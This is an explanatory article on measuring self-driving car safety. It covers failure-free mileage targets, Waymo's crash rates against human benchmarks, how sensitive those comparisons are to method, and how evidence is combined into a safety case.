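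How quickly such a search reduces risk depends on whether the risk comes from a few common hazards or many rare ones. Suppose that about once every 100,000 miles, a vehicle meets a dangerous situation it cannot handle. If these situations come from ten hazards that each occur once every million miles, 10 million miles of driving will almost certainly reveal them all, and engineers can fix them. If they come from 1,000 hazards that each occur once every 100 million miles, 100 million miles will reveal only about 630. Even after engineers fix those, the vehicle will still meet one of the other 370 about once every 270,000 miles.

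*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues against relying on a growing catalogue of scenarios. If rare triggers make up much of the risk, a company may be unable to afford to find enough of them, even if its vehicle handles every known one. The argument depends on how much of the risk comes from rare triggers, which a developer can learn only by continuing to record events and checking how fast new kinds appear.

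### Where the 275 million miles come from

The alternative to adding up the parts is to measure the total on the road. The 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated follow from the same formula as the missing scenario category:

1. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ.
2. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, a run without deaths must have a chance of only 5% if the rate really is F. So (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.
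3. For a very small F, this gives n ≈ 3.0 ÷ F. Statisticians call this the rule of three.
4. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million.

One death in the test period raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. These figures use exact confidence limits for small counts.

Driving those distances would show only that the vehicle is no worse than human drivers. To show that it is 20% better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles. For a 50% chance of detecting it, 5 billion miles would be enough.

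*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such targets rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the targets of 5 and 11 billion miles, over which a fleet would have about 43 and 99 deaths, but a great deal for a much safer vehicle. For a vehicle 80% better than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a target of about 177 million miles. This must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

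In 2016, driving 275 million miles seemed impractical because a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years. Waymo (2026) reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet passed 275 million in July and would have reached roughly 360 million by early December.

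This does not mean that Waymo has met the standard. Its public figures group deaths under "serious injury or worse" instead of counting them separately, so the mileage alone does not show that there were no deaths. The company says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Its miles also come from many versions of the software, whereas the formula is for one unchanging vehicle.

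The benchmark of 1.09 is also a poor match because it counts deaths on all roads, including motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer one. In the areas where Waymo operated, human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles away from motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. By that measure, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

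Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on vehicles of this kind for 2021 to 2024. But Waymo's driverless fleet drove only about 50 million miles in that time. At the human rate of fatal crashes, it would have had 1.1 on average and about a one in three chance of having none.

### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare now. The table gives Waymo's results through June 2026, on ordinary streets only, in crashes per million miles:

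| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, treating the human benchmark as exact. The Waymo count could rise slightly because the company leaves a crash in an "unknown" category until it obtains the police report.

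Results by crash type are more useful to a test designer, because they show which terms of the sum have shrunk. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo gives these figures:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
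| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other types listed | 20 | 3 | −85% |

These rows contain 167 of about 183 Waymo injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes and secondary crashes (those that result from an earlier collision between others) make up 23% of the expected crashes in the table but 66% of Waymo's. If Waymo eliminated every other type, it would still have about 11% of the human total. Further reductions will therefore have to come largely from crashes in which someone else hits the Waymo vehicle.

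The single-vehicle row shows that a vehicle can do better than people even in crash types that have no separate test, so the assumption in the earlier example does not always hold. NHTSA's researchers left out separate tests for losing control and leaving the road, yet these are among the types that Waymo has reduced most. People often leave the road because they are drunk, asleep or speeding, so a system that never drives drunk, falls asleep or speeds can avoid many of these crashes without a test for them.

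The comparison leaves out some kinds of harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police databases count human-driven vehicles in the same way. This is fair, but it excludes crashes between two other cars caused by a badly stopped Waymo vehicle, and illegal passes of school buses that end without a collision. The crash rate, like the tests, therefore misses some failures that only machines have.

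### How firm the Insurance Institute's result is

The 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found is the most independent check so far, although they too had to use Waymo's own mileage. The figure depends on which crashes they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo vehicles.

Counting all 372 would have made Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower. Waymo's advantage would have disappeared only if about 203 had been counted, more than three times the actual number, so a few wrong judgements would not change the conclusion.

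The researchers compared their judgments with notes in the reports about police involvement. They found such notes for 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their method was, if anything, biased against the automated vehicles. The percentages do not fully support this conclusion. Across all companies, they imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted, though officers may attend a crash without writing a report.

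Some of the detailed results are unreliable because they are based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the 95% interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. In Waymo's later figures the rate was clearly below the human rate, with nine injury crashes where 65 were expected. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes.

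About half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes. It cannot explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

Nobody can make the same comparison for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's record is not evidence about the safety of a competitor's vehicle, even if that vehicle has passed similar tests.

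### How much depends on the human benchmark

Waymo and the Insurance Institute both report reductions in crashes, but their results for San Francisco differ sharply. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest for any city. Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes there, much smaller than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

Part of the gap comes from counting different crashes, but the human benchmarks also differ. The next table compares their injury crash rates per million miles. The middle column shows the Institute's rate divided by 0.68 to account for NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

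| City | Institute's human rate | Adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

After the adjustment, the two benchmarks are almost equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high as the Institute's. The main reason is probably that the Institute used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of the city where its vehicles drive most, and dense districts have more crashes per mile.

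Weighting by location is fairer in principle, since a robotaxi in central San Francisco should not be compared with a commuter in a quiet suburb. But it also affects the San Francisco result more than any other choice of method. Without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 there would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's rate varies little between cities, so the size of its reported reduction depends largely on the analyst's estimate of the human rate in each city.

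Unreported crashes matter most when assessing minor damage. For crashes involving a turn at a junction, the rate in naturalistic data is roughly ten times the rate in police data. SHRP 2 recorded about 47 crashes per million miles, of which 19.4% involved such a turn, or about 9 per million miles. Police data show roughly three vehicles in crashes per million miles, of which 27.3% were in this type of crash, or about 0.8 per million miles.

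Suppose an automated fleet reports every contact, however slight, and has two turning crashes per million miles. It would look about two and a half times as dangerous as human drivers when compared with police data, but almost 80% safer when compared with SHRP 2. The second comparison is much fairer, although SHRP 2 includes tyre strikes that a company might not report.

Analysts who have only police data can add an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo does this for injury crashes, and without the correction its overall reduction in those crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction for property damage crashes is larger and less certain. Waymo's page cites NHTSA's estimate of the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would multiply the police figure by 2.5 and 3.3 respectively.

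A company counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Nationally, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, compared with 1.9 crashes. An analyst who used the crash rate would make an automated fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

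Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the overall population of human-driven vehicles. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Because these are claims by other people against the vehicle's insurer, they mostly reflect crashes for which someone holds the vehicle responsible, and are a weaker measure of how often other drivers run into it.

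Naturalistic recordings of ride-hail drivers would be the closest match to a robotaxi's work, with the same kind of trips, streets and stops. The San Francisco ride-hail study by Flannagan and others provides such a benchmark for minor crashes, and Teoh and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with it. But the study covers one city and one period, and its 5.5 million miles are far too few to compare deaths or serious injuries, so police data remain the only practical source for those comparisons.

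All these benchmarks include human drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a vehicle safe. A comparison with alert, sober drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Only simulated tests currently allow that comparison, through reference models such as NIEON.

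### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough to show that a vehicle is safe on the road, so developers combine several kinds in a safety case. It begins with a main claim, usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The developer divides this into smaller claims, sets a standard for each, and supplies evidence that the vehicle meets it. A reviewer can then question a claim, its evidence, or whether the evidence supports the claim.

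The evidence for the crash-rate part of such a case corresponds roughly to the terms of the sum:

| Part of the sum | Main evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash in tested situations | Simulation and track tests against a reference driver | The tests are too easy or the simulator is inaccurate |
| Exposure | Naturalistic recordings and fleet data | The streets or the vehicle's own habits change |
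| Untested situations | Hazard analysis, coverage measures and supervised driving | Rare hazards that nobody has met |
| Total | Crash rates after launch | Too few serious crashes, or an unsuitable benchmark |

Different kinds of evidence can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but only if they are independent. If engineers use the same fleet recordings to build the simulator, choose the tests and estimate exposure, one gap in those recordings can weaken three rows of the table.

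Before Waymo releases new software, it checks the vehicle's hardware, driving behaviour and operations against set criteria, and it explains in a safety case why those criteria are adequate. After release, it uses crash rates to check whether the process worked, but it says explicitly that they are not meant to establish what is safe enough. Waymo also argues that its vehicles, which drive millions of miles a week, regularly meet difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and could not have such low crash rates if they handled them badly.

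That argument is strong for hazards that occur every week but weak for those that occur once in 100 million miles. *Positive Trust Balance* is mainly about the rare kind. It supports the usual engineering practice of finding triggers, fixing them and adding them to the catalogue, but treats monitoring after launch as equally essential. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar position from the mileage figures. They recommended simulation and scenario tests because road miles alone could not be enough. They still expected some uncertainty to remain, so they also proposed pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

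Scenario tests are most valuable when the software changes. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. At its past crash rates, it would have about 11 injury crashes in that distance but only 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death. If a new release tripled the rate of serious crashes, the fleet would still have a better than even chance of having none in the first month. Simulated tests can expose the fault behind such an increase before any passenger rides with the new software, if they include a situation that triggers it.
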